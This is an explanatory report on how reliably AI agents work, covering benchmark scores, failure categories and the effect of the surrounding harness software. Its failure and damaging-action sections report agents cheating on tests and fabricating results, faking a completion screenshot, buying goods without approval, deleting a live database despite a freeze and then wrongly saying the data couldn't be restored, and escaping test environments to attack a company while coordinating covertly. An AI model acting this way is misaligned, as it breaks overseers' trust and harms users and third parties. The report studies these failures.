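Rabanser and colleagues' own data reveal little about rare disasters, though. GPT-5.5's 6.4% is five of 78 runs. If an agent wiped out a customer's account once in every 1,000 runs, 78 runs would have a 92% chance of including no such case. GAIA adds little evidence, because an agent that only answers questions has few opportunities to do harm, and nearly every model scored 1.00 there. Rabanser and colleagues describe most of the violations on τ-bench as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's average of 0.6 is above the weight for medium severity.

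### Has reliability stalled?

Rabanser and colleagues found only small reliability gains over 24 months of model releases, and they call this an industry-wide plateau. In their post about the preprint, they acknowledge that a straight-line extension of the trend would reach perfect reliability in three years. They reject that forecast because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

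By that standard, each new model should be judged by the fraction of the remaining shortfall it removes. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the failure rate on GAIA halved, but the gap to a perfect reliability score shrank by less than a fifth. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, failures on τ-bench fell by 48% and the reliability gap by about 40%. Reliability clearly improved more slowly than accuracy on GAIA's open-ended questions, but it improved nearly as fast on τ-bench's more structured customer-service tasks, so "plateau" is too strong a word.

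The scoring method also makes progress look slower, because the overall average includes robustness, which was close to its maximum from the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 0.93 for robustness on τ-bench, so perfect robustness in its successor would have added only about 0.02 to the overall average.

Predictability has the opposite effect. For the overall average, the researchers measure it with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. An agent that always claims complete certainty gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its predictability score rises whenever it gets more tasks right, even if it is no better at recognizing its mistakes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on τ-bench, only slightly more than the 0.837 it would have scored by reporting 79.5% confidence on every task. Predictability accounts for nearly two-thirds of its reliability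 gain over GPT-5.2, so much of that gain may be higher accuracy.

Two benchmarks are too few for a firm conclusion. GPT-5.5 ranks second of the 15 agents on τ-bench but eighth on GAIA, so a third benchmark could easily change the order again. The time limits were five minutes per task on τ-bench and ten on GAIA, so the results can't show how reliability changes over several hours, when errors accumulate and the context window fills up. Neither benchmark includes tasks that produce a deliverable like a sales report.

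Faults in a benchmark can also look like faults in an agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reliability was 0.74 on the original τ-bench tasks, 24 of which had errors, and 0.81 on the corrected set. That was a bigger improvement than moving to Gemini 3.1 Pro brought. Before the final version, Princeton University found that the harness for GAIA let agents reach the answers in several ways, including through a file on the test computer. A missing software component had also made agents fail every task that involved an Excel file.

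The study used only one harness for each benchmark, but the choice of harness can matter a lot. One example comes from Princeton University's *HAL*, the team's wider collection of agent tests. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better in Claude Code than in the team's own harness that the team declared the benchmark solved.

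Another objection is that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. This must eventually be true mathematically, because an agent with an average success rate of 95% can't have an outcome consistency below 0.81, and at 99% the minimum is 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that agents are far from such rates on realistic tasks. They think that for high-stakes, unsupervised work, reliability remains a separate concern until accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that current kinds of agent are on course to get there.

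### Does it matter if the agent works in a different order?

A third of the consistency score depends on whether an agent takes similar actions in each run. One metric compares the mix of actions, and another compares their order by counting the changes needed to turn one run's sequence into another's. Agents did much better on the first metric because they tended to use the same tools each time but in a different order.

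For many tasks, it does no harm if an agent's steps change order from one run to the next. A manager won't notice whether the agent opened October's report before or after querying the database. Trying different approaches can even help when one is blocked. But order matters if an auditor has to follow what the agent did, or if some steps must come before others. An agent that emails the report before checking the totals has made a serious mistake, even though it used all the right tools.

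Counting varied sequences of actions as unreliable hides some progress. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, outcome consistency on GAIA rose from 0.73 to 0.83, while the actions became less similar across runs. The combined consistency score, which includes two action metrics, rose only from 0.72 to 0.76. Without those metrics, it would have risen from 0.69 to 0.78. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied actions can be desirable and suggest leaving these metrics out where they don't matter. An employer who cares only about the finished report should leave them out.

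### Results for the agents of late 2026

The newest model in the Princeton study is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so the study doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or the latest Claude models. The best available evidence about those models comes from repeated runs on tests of professional work.

GPT-6 Astra completed 56.3% of the tasks in APEX-Agents 1.1 on all four attempts (its Pass^4 score) and failed at least once on the other 43.7%. Its success rate on a single attempt was at most 68.6%, the leader's rate. An agent with a 68.6% chance of success on every task would complete only 22% of them all four times. Astra is much closer to an agent that either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. At least 82% of its successful attempts were on tasks that it completed every time, and its outcome consistency over the four runs was at least 0.65.

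Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports similar reliability for an older model. Toloka, which supplies data to AI developers, ran 18 models five times on what it calls routine enterprise tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 52% of tasks in all five runs, while most models outside the leading group scored below 20%. Toloka's tasks differ from Mercor's, so comparing the two figures can't establish a trend. But in both tests, the best agent reliably solved only a little over half the tasks.

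These results don't cover robustness, calibration or harm. No comparable measurements yet show whether the lag in the Princeton data has grown or shrunk since May.

### What an employer would have to test

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply this definition to AI and argue that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't meet this standard, and offer them as a way to compare agents until researchers agree on what counts as a failure.

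An employer with a single task in mind can define reliability more exactly. For the November sales report, the employer might count any wrong total or any branch transfer left in as a failure, given the current database and October's format. The employer could then test the agent by running it repeatedly on past months, with the instructions worded in different ways. Pan and colleagues would also count it as reliable behaviour if the agent found that a region's data was missing and asked for help instead of inventing a figure.

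To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, an employer needs 299 runs in a row without a failure. For a failure rate below 0.1%, it needs almost 3,000. An organisation that handles thousands of refunds a week can collect that many runs quickly, but a company that writes one sales report a month would have to build test cases from old data. Pan and colleagues add that the results may no longer hold once the model, the prompt or a tool changes, and the affected parts then need testing again.

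How consistent an agent needs to be depends on whether someone reviews its work before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their inconsistency because programmers review their suggestions. An agent that is right 90% of the time and unpredictably wrong otherwise could be a useful assistant but still be unfit to issue refunds by itself.

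## In what ways do agents fail, and how often do they crash?

Agents seldom crash in tests. Much more often, they finish and hand over work that is incomplete, wrong or below standard. Only 3.8% of the runs that Sun and colleagues analysed for Agents' Last Exam reached the five-hour time limit, but even the best agent fell short of full marks on 76% of the tasks. Agents can also appear to succeed by cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports cheating in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours.

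The table sorts failures by what the user sees, with the November sales report as the example.

| Failure | What the manager might see |
|---|---|
| Crash | An error message or a run that never ends, and no usable report |
| Early stop | Figures for three of the five regions, and a note that the rest weren't available |
| Wrong result | A complete report that still includes the branch transfers |
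| Unreported failure | A complete report with invented figures for a region whose file wouldn't open |
| Damaging action | A deleted customer database, or an email to the whole sales force |

The categories overlap, because an agent that gets a total wrong will normally also tell the manager that the report is ready. The label "unreported failure" is most useful when the run contained signs of the problem that the agent's closing message left out.

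Some percentages below are shares of all runs, while others are shares of failed runs or of apparent successes, so adding them together doesn't give an overall failure rate.

### Crashes

A run may stop partway through the task when it reaches the harness's limit on steps, time or cost, or when it fills the context window. It can also end because a tool or server fails, although agents coped well with occasional faults in the Princeton tests.

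Agents often stop making progress long before they reach their step limit. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents ask for help when they should, classifies more than 3,600 failures. In one type, the agent keeps examining the structure of a database until it runs out of steps, without ever running the query it needs.

Giving agents more time doesn't necessarily help. *AgenticDataBench* (2026), a test of data-science work, found that raising the overall limits only prolonged unproductive loops, and that allowing more time for each step could make agents' reasoning worse. Some agents got stuck on trivial errors. For example, Codex, running the model Qwen3.5, often failed to fix commands with errors as small as a missing quotation mark.

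Agents' Last Exam has the clearest figures for the share of all runs that timed out. The harness stopped any run that reached five hours, and the usual checks scored whatever files the agent had saved.

| Tasks | Runs that timed out | Average score of those runs | Average score of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest group | 3.1% | 39.2 | 48.6 |
| Group covering all 55 fields | 3.2% | 17.7 | 25.9 |
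| Hardest group | 6.4% | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Time-outs explain very little of the agents' poor performance. No agent passed more than 24% of the tasks, so time-outs can account for at most one failure in 20. If the timed-out runs had scored as well as the others, the overall average would have risen by only about half a point out of 100.

A time-out doesn't always ruin an agent's work. Codex's timed-out runs scored an average of 35.1, close to the 36.8 for its other runs. Google's Gemini CLI averaged 3.3 when it timed out and 35.4 when it didn't. These figures probably rest on few runs, but they suggest that a time-out does less damage if the agent saves usable files as it works.

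The time-out rate ranged from 0.3% to 5.7% among the harnesses with at least one time-out. OpenHands had the lowest of these rates, but also the lowest pass rate of the six agents compared on command-line tasks. A low time-out rate isn't necessarily a good sign, because an agent can avoid time-outs by stopping too soon.

Agents also crash in ways other than timing out. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), which tests whether agents can work out what a project really requires, examined 100 failed runs by 12 models. It found that 24 had ended in what it calls behavioural collapse, such as an endless loop of identical calls or a full context window. Small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families accounted for 18 of the failed runs, and 14 of those ended in collapse. Among the other models, 10 of 82 failed runs did, or about one in eight. The causes included malformed tool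 calls at the first step, exhausted budgets, and resubmitting identical work.

Agents could crash more or less often in a company than in these tests. A test run starts on a freshly prepared computer, whereas an office agent may encounter expired passwords and programs that have changed since last month. But most office tasks are much shorter than the projects in Agents' Last Exam. If an agent produced one report every working day and 3.8% of its runs timed out, the manager would get no report on nine or ten days a year. The manager would notice each time and could run the agent again or ask the analyst.

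Spending limits can also stop a run. For its July tests on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety set budgets so that not too many projects would reach the limit, but it doesn't say how many did.

### Early stops

A model can end its run at any point by writing a message without a tool call. It may have concluded that the task is impossible or lost track of what the user asked for.

Early stops and missing deliverables made up 17% of the failures that Sun and colleagues classified for one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7. In one music task, the agent had to turn a recording into a printable score, a MIDI file (which tells electronic instruments what to play) and a screenshot. It exported the MIDI file, but the evaluators couldn't confirm the other two, so it scored zero before anyone checked the notes.

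Agents seem more likely to give up when the obstacle is obvious. *DataClawBench* (2026) tests agents on financial data analysis and records where each failed run first went wrong. When the problem was looking up a fact about a company or other entity, the agent gave up in 45.7% of the failed runs. It could often see that a row or field was missing. When the problem involved combining figures, statistics or rankings, agents were more likely to give a wrong answer.

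Giving up is better for the user than giving a wrong answer, provided that the agent explains why it gave up. A manager who reads "I couldn't find the southern region's orders" knows what to fix, whereas a wrong ranking of the regions looks like a right one. *DataClawBench* also found that stronger agents tend to go wrong later in the analysis than weaker ones. Their failed work may therefore contain more correct material, which could make the error harder to spot.

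### Wrong and substandard results

Mazeika and colleagues analysed about 400 evaluations from the first round of the Remote Labor Index and sorted the problems into four categories. A deliverable could have problems in more than one category.

| Problem | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or otherwise unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

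The incomplete work included eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. Other agents submitted childlike drawings made of basic shapes, floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, and pictures of a house that changed from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues think many of these failures happened because agents couldn't check and correct their own work, especially when checking required looking, listening or trying something out.

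The percentages add up to 113.7%, so if every deliverable had at least one problem, no more than about 14% had more than one. Evaluators may have recorded mainly the most obvious problem in each deliverable. They can't judge the quality of a video that won't open, so poor quality probably affected more than 45.6% of deliverables.

Between 36% and 53% of the deliverables were incomplete or had unusable files, depending on how much those two categories overlap. A short script can catch many of these faults by trying to open every file and comparing a video's length with the brief, then send the work back to the agent. Poor quality is harder to catch automatically, as the Center for AI Safety found when its automated judge rated work too highly.

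These figures describe agents from 2025, and the mix of problems has probably changed as acceptance rates have risen. Fable 5's ring, for example, was complete but poorly finished, with crude prongs.

Agents' Last Exam classifies the failed runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.7, excluding time-outs, by cause rather than symptom.

| Cause | Share of classified failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong strategy | 30% |
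| Missing specialist knowledge | 25% |
| Early stop or missing deliverable | 17% |
| Wrong format or location for the output | 10% |
| Bugs and calculation errors | 8% |
| Invented data or results | 6% |
| Trouble operating graphical programs | 4% |

Sun and colleagues classify 47% of failures as failures of approach, in which the agent used the wrong strategy or stopped early. Another 31% are failures of understanding, in which the agent lacked knowledge or made things up, and the remaining 22% are failures of execution. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is specialist knowledge.

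The paper's own categories don't support that conclusion very well. Its "wrong strategy" category is reserved for errors that did not come from ignorance of the field, such as breaking an explicit instruction, so missing knowledge accounts for only 25% of failures. An agent that ignores an instruction to leave out branch transfers needs to compare the finished report with the request, rather than know more about accounting.

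The breakdown is also less certain than its exact percentages suggest, because AI models classified the failures. Codex wrote an analysis of each failed run, and GPT-4o assigned each analysis to a single cause. The AI judge in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* gave almost perfectly consistent results when its developers reran it, but it could have made the same mistakes both times.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* identifies more specific errors in its 100 failed runs. In 25, the agent replaced a rule in the project's documents with one of its own and defended it from one submission to the next. In 11, it fixed the example someone had pointed out but not the underlying problem. In the sales report, that would mean removing the branch transfers from the northern total, which the manager had complained about, but leaving them in the totals for the other regions. In another 10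 runs, the agent adopted a mistaken belief of the project's owner even though the records contradicted it.

In the most surprising group, which contained 21 runs, the agent ran a check that displayed the fault but failed to fix it in any of its four submissions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* has a similar category for agents that submit an answer despite explicit evidence that it is wrong. More testing wouldn't have helped these agents, since they already had the result they needed. A harness could help by rejecting the work until the check passes.

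### Faked and falsely reported work

GPT-5.5's bathroom redesign is a simple example of work that looks finished but isn't. It included an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model was malformed. A designer would normally produce such a picture from the model, so a client who approved it might discover only later that the model didn't contain the room shown in the picture.

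METR has the best evidence on how often agents cheat on software tasks. It counts an agent as cheating when the agent exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method to get a better score. If at least 16% of apparent successes on the longest tasks involved cheating, at most 84 of every 100 were genuine.

The cheating rate accompanies METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The rate is a minimum because reviewers can count only the cheating they detect. It applies to the hardest tasks, where an honest solution is least likely to work, so the rate on routine tasks could be much lower.

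METR (2026) tested a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. The model's estimated 50% time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating. It was about 11.3 hours when runs with cheating counted as failures, which is METR's normal method, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

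METR doesn't give the cheating rate as a percentage, and notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Cheating also occurs outside METR's tests. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

Agents that exploit loopholes likely learn to do so in training, because reinforcement learning rewards work that passes a check, even if it passes through a loophole. Researchers call exploiting such loopholes reward hacking. NIST, the US government's standards institute, says developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it.

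Some false reports are honest mistakes. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output and rarely examine it critically. An agent that misses its own errors will report that the work is correct, and a manager can't tell this from a fabrication by reading the closing message. The practical consequences are similar, although an honest mistake is usually easier to find because the agent hasn't hidden it.

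Office work has fewer hidden tests to exploit than software does, so METR's 16% can't be applied directly to sales reports. A person usually checks the work instead of a scoring program, and an agent can satisfy that person with something that only looks right. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an agent, from METR's collection of incidents, that faked a screenshot of a web application and presented it as proof that the work was complete. A manager should therefore ask for evidence that can be checked at the source, such as the query behind a total, and run that query.

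METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt, and that OpenAI found relevant incidents by monitoring its internal use of the model and reported them to METR. But if a future model is caught cheating less often, it might be cheating less or it might have learned to avoid detection.

### Damaging actions

Most of the failures so far leave the user with bad work that they can throw away, but a damaging action changes something outside that work. The closest thing to a measured rate of damaging actions comes from the Princeton study's simulated airline, where GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five of 78 runs, mostly with limited harm. Real cases show more clearly which safeguards failed.

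In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's browser agent Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. Without asking him, Operator bought a dozen through the grocery service Instacart for $31.43, including fees. OpenAI had promised that Operator would ask for approval before a purchase. The company acknowledged that this safeguard had failed and said it was improving it.

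The second case could have cost much more. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback function.

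Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company introduced automatic separation between the development and live databases, and said it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. The separation is the more important change because an agent can't delete a database that its harness gives it no access to. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, which an agent can ignore or lose, and it left the agent able to delete the data.

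Even technical barriers can fail against more capable agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of an internal test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. It later emerged that the OpenAI agents had been communicating with one another. The case led to a US Senate hearing on September 30, which METR's president describes in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026).

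The Hugging Face attack shows that a developer can misjudge what its own agents can reach. It came from internal testing, so it isn't evidence that an office assistant preparing a budget would do the same. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents also took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

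These cases can't be used to estimate how often agents do damage, because nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. The same is true of the 44 incidents METR collected from public reports, its own tests and the companies' private disclosures, in which agents exceeded their instructions, deceived people or both. METR concluded in the first half of 2026 that agents facing hard tasks routinely did these things to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

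## How much does the software around the model matter?

A run that outgrows the context window can't continue unless the harness frees up space, and weaker models often depend on their harness for much more. But switching between established harnesses usually changes the cost of the work more than the success rate. In the most careful comparison so far, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the agent with no changes.

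### One long run, part by part

Most parts of a harness address a particular failure. Suppose the sales manager asks a coding agent to build a small web application that collects figures from regional managers and produces the monthly report. The job takes several hours, so the agent is likely to meet most of these failures in one run. Developers describe many of the remedies in accounts of their own products, which explain the mechanisms well but rarely measure how much each one helps.

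The context window is the first problem, because file contents and test results take up most of it after an hour. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a simple harness to compare remedies. In the full version, when the history passes 60% of the usable window, the harness replaces old, bulky tool results with short placeholders. If the history still passes 85%, the model summarises the oldest part. The original request and the latest steps stay word for word. The agent would keep the instruction to leave out branch transfers but lose the contents of a file it opened an hour ago.

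Summaries can drop details, such as why an earlier fix failed. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes in Codex across context windows and search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI gave no figures for the gain. Fan and colleagues had given some of their agents a tool for retrieving removed text, but the stronger models hardly used it and success didn't improve.

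Some models stopped work before their context window was full. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached what it took to be its limit, and that compaction alone didn't fix this. Anthropic's engineers added resets, in which the harness clears the window and starts a new agent with a written handover.

A new agent starts with no information about the sales application, so the state of the project has to be recorded. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a way to do this. According to a summary by the conference organiser AI Engineer, one agent first turns the request into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. It also creates a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which stores successive versions of the code. The next agent can then read that the entry form works but the report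 still omits the south. The list can also keep an agent from stopping early, because it shows which features are unfinished.

Some independent evidence supports keeping such records. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) removed parts of a harness for small models, in two sizes, to measure how much each part helped. For the larger model, removing the progress record and the controls that depend on it reduced performance nearly twice as much as removing a file of accumulated lessons. Removing several rules that constrained the agent's behaviour made no measurable difference.

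Next, the agent edits a file and misspells a variable name. Fan and colleagues' harness runs a quick check after every edit to a Python file and adds any errors to the tool result, so the model can fix them before using a step to run the full tests. Such outside feedback seems to matter. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that repairs succeed when the harness returns a usable signal, while agents' final checks against their own criteria often miss real errors. If the agent has omitted branch transfers from its code, it will probably leave them out of its tests too.

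Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that, on three benchmarks, agents that verified their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and it may arise because agents find it easier to check their work on tasks they would have solved anyway.

On two of the three benchmarks, almost every run included at least one failed tool call. A good harness returns the error to the model as an ordinary result so the model can try something else. To prevent endless loops, Fan and colleagues' harness prompts the model to change its approach after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures.

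An error message won't help if the computer running the harness crashes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that originally kept everything in one container, a sealed-off software environment, and lost the whole session if the container failed. Anthropic moved the event log outside the container so that a new harness can read it and resume from the last event. A fault in the fourth hour then doesn't force the agent to start the sales application over. Files that existed only in the failed container could still be lost, which is another reason to save the code regularly.

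When an agent says it has finished building an application, a second agent checks the work by opening the application in a browser and clicking through it as a user would. Anthropic separated the two roles because it found that agents confidently praise their own mediocre work. If the application falls below the threshold on any criterion, the second agent sends it back with detailed comments. Anthropic had to tune the second agent several times, because early versions found real faults in the work and then reasoned their way to approving it.

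yx-yan's *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart* describes a trial in which Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making video games. A single agent took 20 minutes and $9, but the characters in its game didn't respond to the controls. A harness with a planner, a worker and a critic took six hours and $200, and its game worked, with some rough edges. The trial compared only one build of each kind, judged by the engineer who had designed the harness, so it shows that the extra parts can help but not how often they do.

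The last parts limit what the agent can do. Fan and colleagues' harness blocks access to files outside the project folder, refuses to overwrite a file that the agent hasn't read, and allows some actions, denies others and requires approval for the rest. Anthropic keeps passwords in a vault that the agent's code can't reach, and a separate program uses them on the agent's behalf. The sales application could then read customer records without the agent having the database password.

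### The critic on the Remote Labor Index

In the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 runs of the Remote Labor Index, a worker agent produced each deliverable, and a critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief. The worker revised the deliverable until the critic accepted it or the project reached its limit of 24 hours or $50 ($150 for Fable 5). The Center also set the models to reason at length and provided a powerful graphics processor for tasks that needed one.

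The Center says this loop improves results, but doesn't say by how much. The best score roughly doubled from Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork to Opus 4.8 in Claude Code with the critic, but the model, the harness and the checking all changed, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The Center didn't publish a run of Opus 4.6 in the new setup, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the model.

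The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 better isolates the model's effect, since both ran in Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high, so much of that gain probably came from the model. Fable 5 also had three times the budget, though its higher prices would have offset at least part of that advantage.

### One model in several harnesses

An agent's results vary from run to run, so two harnesses can appear to differ when neither is better. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared the differences between harnesses with the variation across repeated runs. Liu and Han tested seven models on bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with only a command line and no compaction. They cut off internet access after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 71% of early runs.

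On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness (the software around the model) changed 13% of the outcomes, the same share as repeating a run. Changing the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a gap of more than five points in eight of the 12 comparisons between harnesses. For one model that edited spreadsheets in all three harnesses, they could rule out a gap of more than two points.

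The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. It failed 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, but by less than two points on the larger set.

Other comparisons use tasks closer to office work. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses on 300 tasks such as cleaning sales data and collecting documents. Sun and colleagues ran two models in several harnesses on Agents' Last Exam. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a collection of published results, includes scores for GPT-5.4 in three harnesses on CocoaBench, another agent test. The table shows how much success and cost varied when the same model ran in different harnesses.

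| Source | Model | Harnesses | Success | Highest cost ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, hardest tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 80% to 84% | 1.1 |
| Liu and Han, hardest tasks | GLM-5.3-Flash | 3 | 40% to 49% | 3.2 to 4.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 5 | 19.1% to 24.0% | about 3.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 13.2% to 20.4% | about 1.7 |
| Yao and colleagues, average score | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 66.5 to 73.1 | at least 3.0 |
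| *Every Eval Ever* | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 36.6% to 45.1% | 3.1 |

Most results outside Liu and Han's study come from single runs, so chance accounts for some of the spread in success. The cost differences seem more reliable, because when Liu and Han repeated their runs with two of the models, the harnesses ranked in the same order by cost.

A harness affects cost through the standing instructions it sends at every step, the amount of history it keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, while mini-SWE-agent's take up 800. Yet with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent needed 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and used the most tokens of all the harnesses compared. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found a wider gap between harnesses, which differed 40-fold in token use but by at most eight points in success rate.

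Average scores can hide differences that a manager would care about. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of tasks completed in full varied by nine points between Yao and colleagues' harnesses, more than the average score did. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna had to collect documents from several people. With one harness, it overlooked one person's valid declaration, recorded it as missing and sent that person a needless reminder. Its final check didn't catch the mistake because the files agreed with one another. With another harness, the same model handled that person's documents correctly.

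In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished runs that solved the task from runs that only ended normally. Across 52,168 runs, the harness whose runs most often ended normally with a given model didn't always solve the most tasks. The researchers also warn that low token use can mean the agent gave up early, so the cheapest harness per run may not be the cheapest per solved task.

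A company's model does not always work best in that company's own harness. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam in Anthropic's Claude Code but 20.4% in Cursor, a rival coding product. On professional patent work, *PatentAgentBench* (2026) found that six models averaged 30.3 in Claude Code and 24.1 to 25.4 in three other harnesses. Opus, however, did best in one of the other three.

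Some older comparisons suggest much larger effects. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that GPT-5 scored between 33.9% and 49.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, depending on the harness. Those figures come from a public leaderboard, so the submissions may have differed in other ways too. How the harness is connected to the test can also matter more than the harness itself. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a coding benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

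Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard compared a general-purpose harness with specialised ones, using models from 2025. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and 11 of 12 on fixing software, although the general one was usually cheaper. Kapoor and colleagues also report two runs of a web-browsing test that cost $171 and $1,577, but those runs used different models as well as different harnesses.

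A specialised harness can also go out of date. *Every Eval Ever* lists Opus 4.5 at 42.2% on the paper-reproduction benchmark in Princeton's specialised harness, below the older Opus 4.1 at 51.1%. Yet Opus 4.5 had effectively solved the same benchmark in Claude Code. Anyone who had tested the models only in the specialised harness would have concluded that the newer one was worse.

### Do stronger models need less help?

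Osmani argues in *Agent Harness Engineering* that a decent model in a great harness beats a great model in a bad one. Fan and colleagues report an extreme case in which their largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, fixed 6.4% of the bugs with a window of only 32,000 tokens and no compaction, while their smallest fixed 23.8% with summaries. Summaries raised the large model's score to 58.4%, close to the 59.8% it reached without them in a window four times the size.

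That case depends on a harness that lacks an essential part. Averaged over four models, managing the context added 35.7 points with the smallest context window but only 2.7 with a window of 128,000 tokens, because most runs fit in the larger window. Among complete harnesses, Osmani's rule holds mainly for models that are already close in ability. On Yao and colleagues' tasks, GLM-5.3 in its best harness outscored GPT-5.6 Sol in its worst. But in Liu and Han's tests, Opus 5.5 fixed at least 36 of the 45 hardest bugs in every harness, while none of the other six models fixed more than 27 in any harness.

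The opposing view is that better models make much of this software unnecessary. Yao and colleagues found that the scores of models with higher averages varied less between harnesses. Written plans raised the smallest Nemotron model's success on bug fixes by 11.6 points, mainly by keeping it going until it made an edit, but they left the two strongest models' success almost unchanged while cutting their cost by about 30%. The largest Nemotron model did slightly better with just a command line than with a full set of tools, at about half the cost. But a capable Mistral model fixed far fewer bugs without those tools, so a model's strength isn't the only factor.

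Anthropic has removed several parts of its agent software that helped its older models. Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early, but Opus 4.5 did not, so the context resets used to counter this became what Anthropic calls "dead weight". The software for building applications had also divided the work into short stages, and a critic checked each one. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the stages and moved the critic to the end of the run.

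Anthropic first tried simplifying the harness drastically but couldn't match its earlier results, so it began removing one part at a time. Without the planner, Opus 4.6 built less ambitious applications. The critic became a waste of money on work the model could already do reliably, but it still caught serious gaps in harder projects. In a music program that cost $124 to build, it found that the record button didn't record anything. This may explain why the Center for AI Safety found a critic so useful on freelance projects, most of which the agents still couldn't complete.

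Newer harness software doesn't necessarily improve results either. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model on 50 bug-fixing tasks. It found no significant improvement in success, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Liu and Han gave Claude Opus 5 a year-old release of Claude Code, and it came within one task of its usual result. It also did so with versions without the file-editing tools or without the command line.

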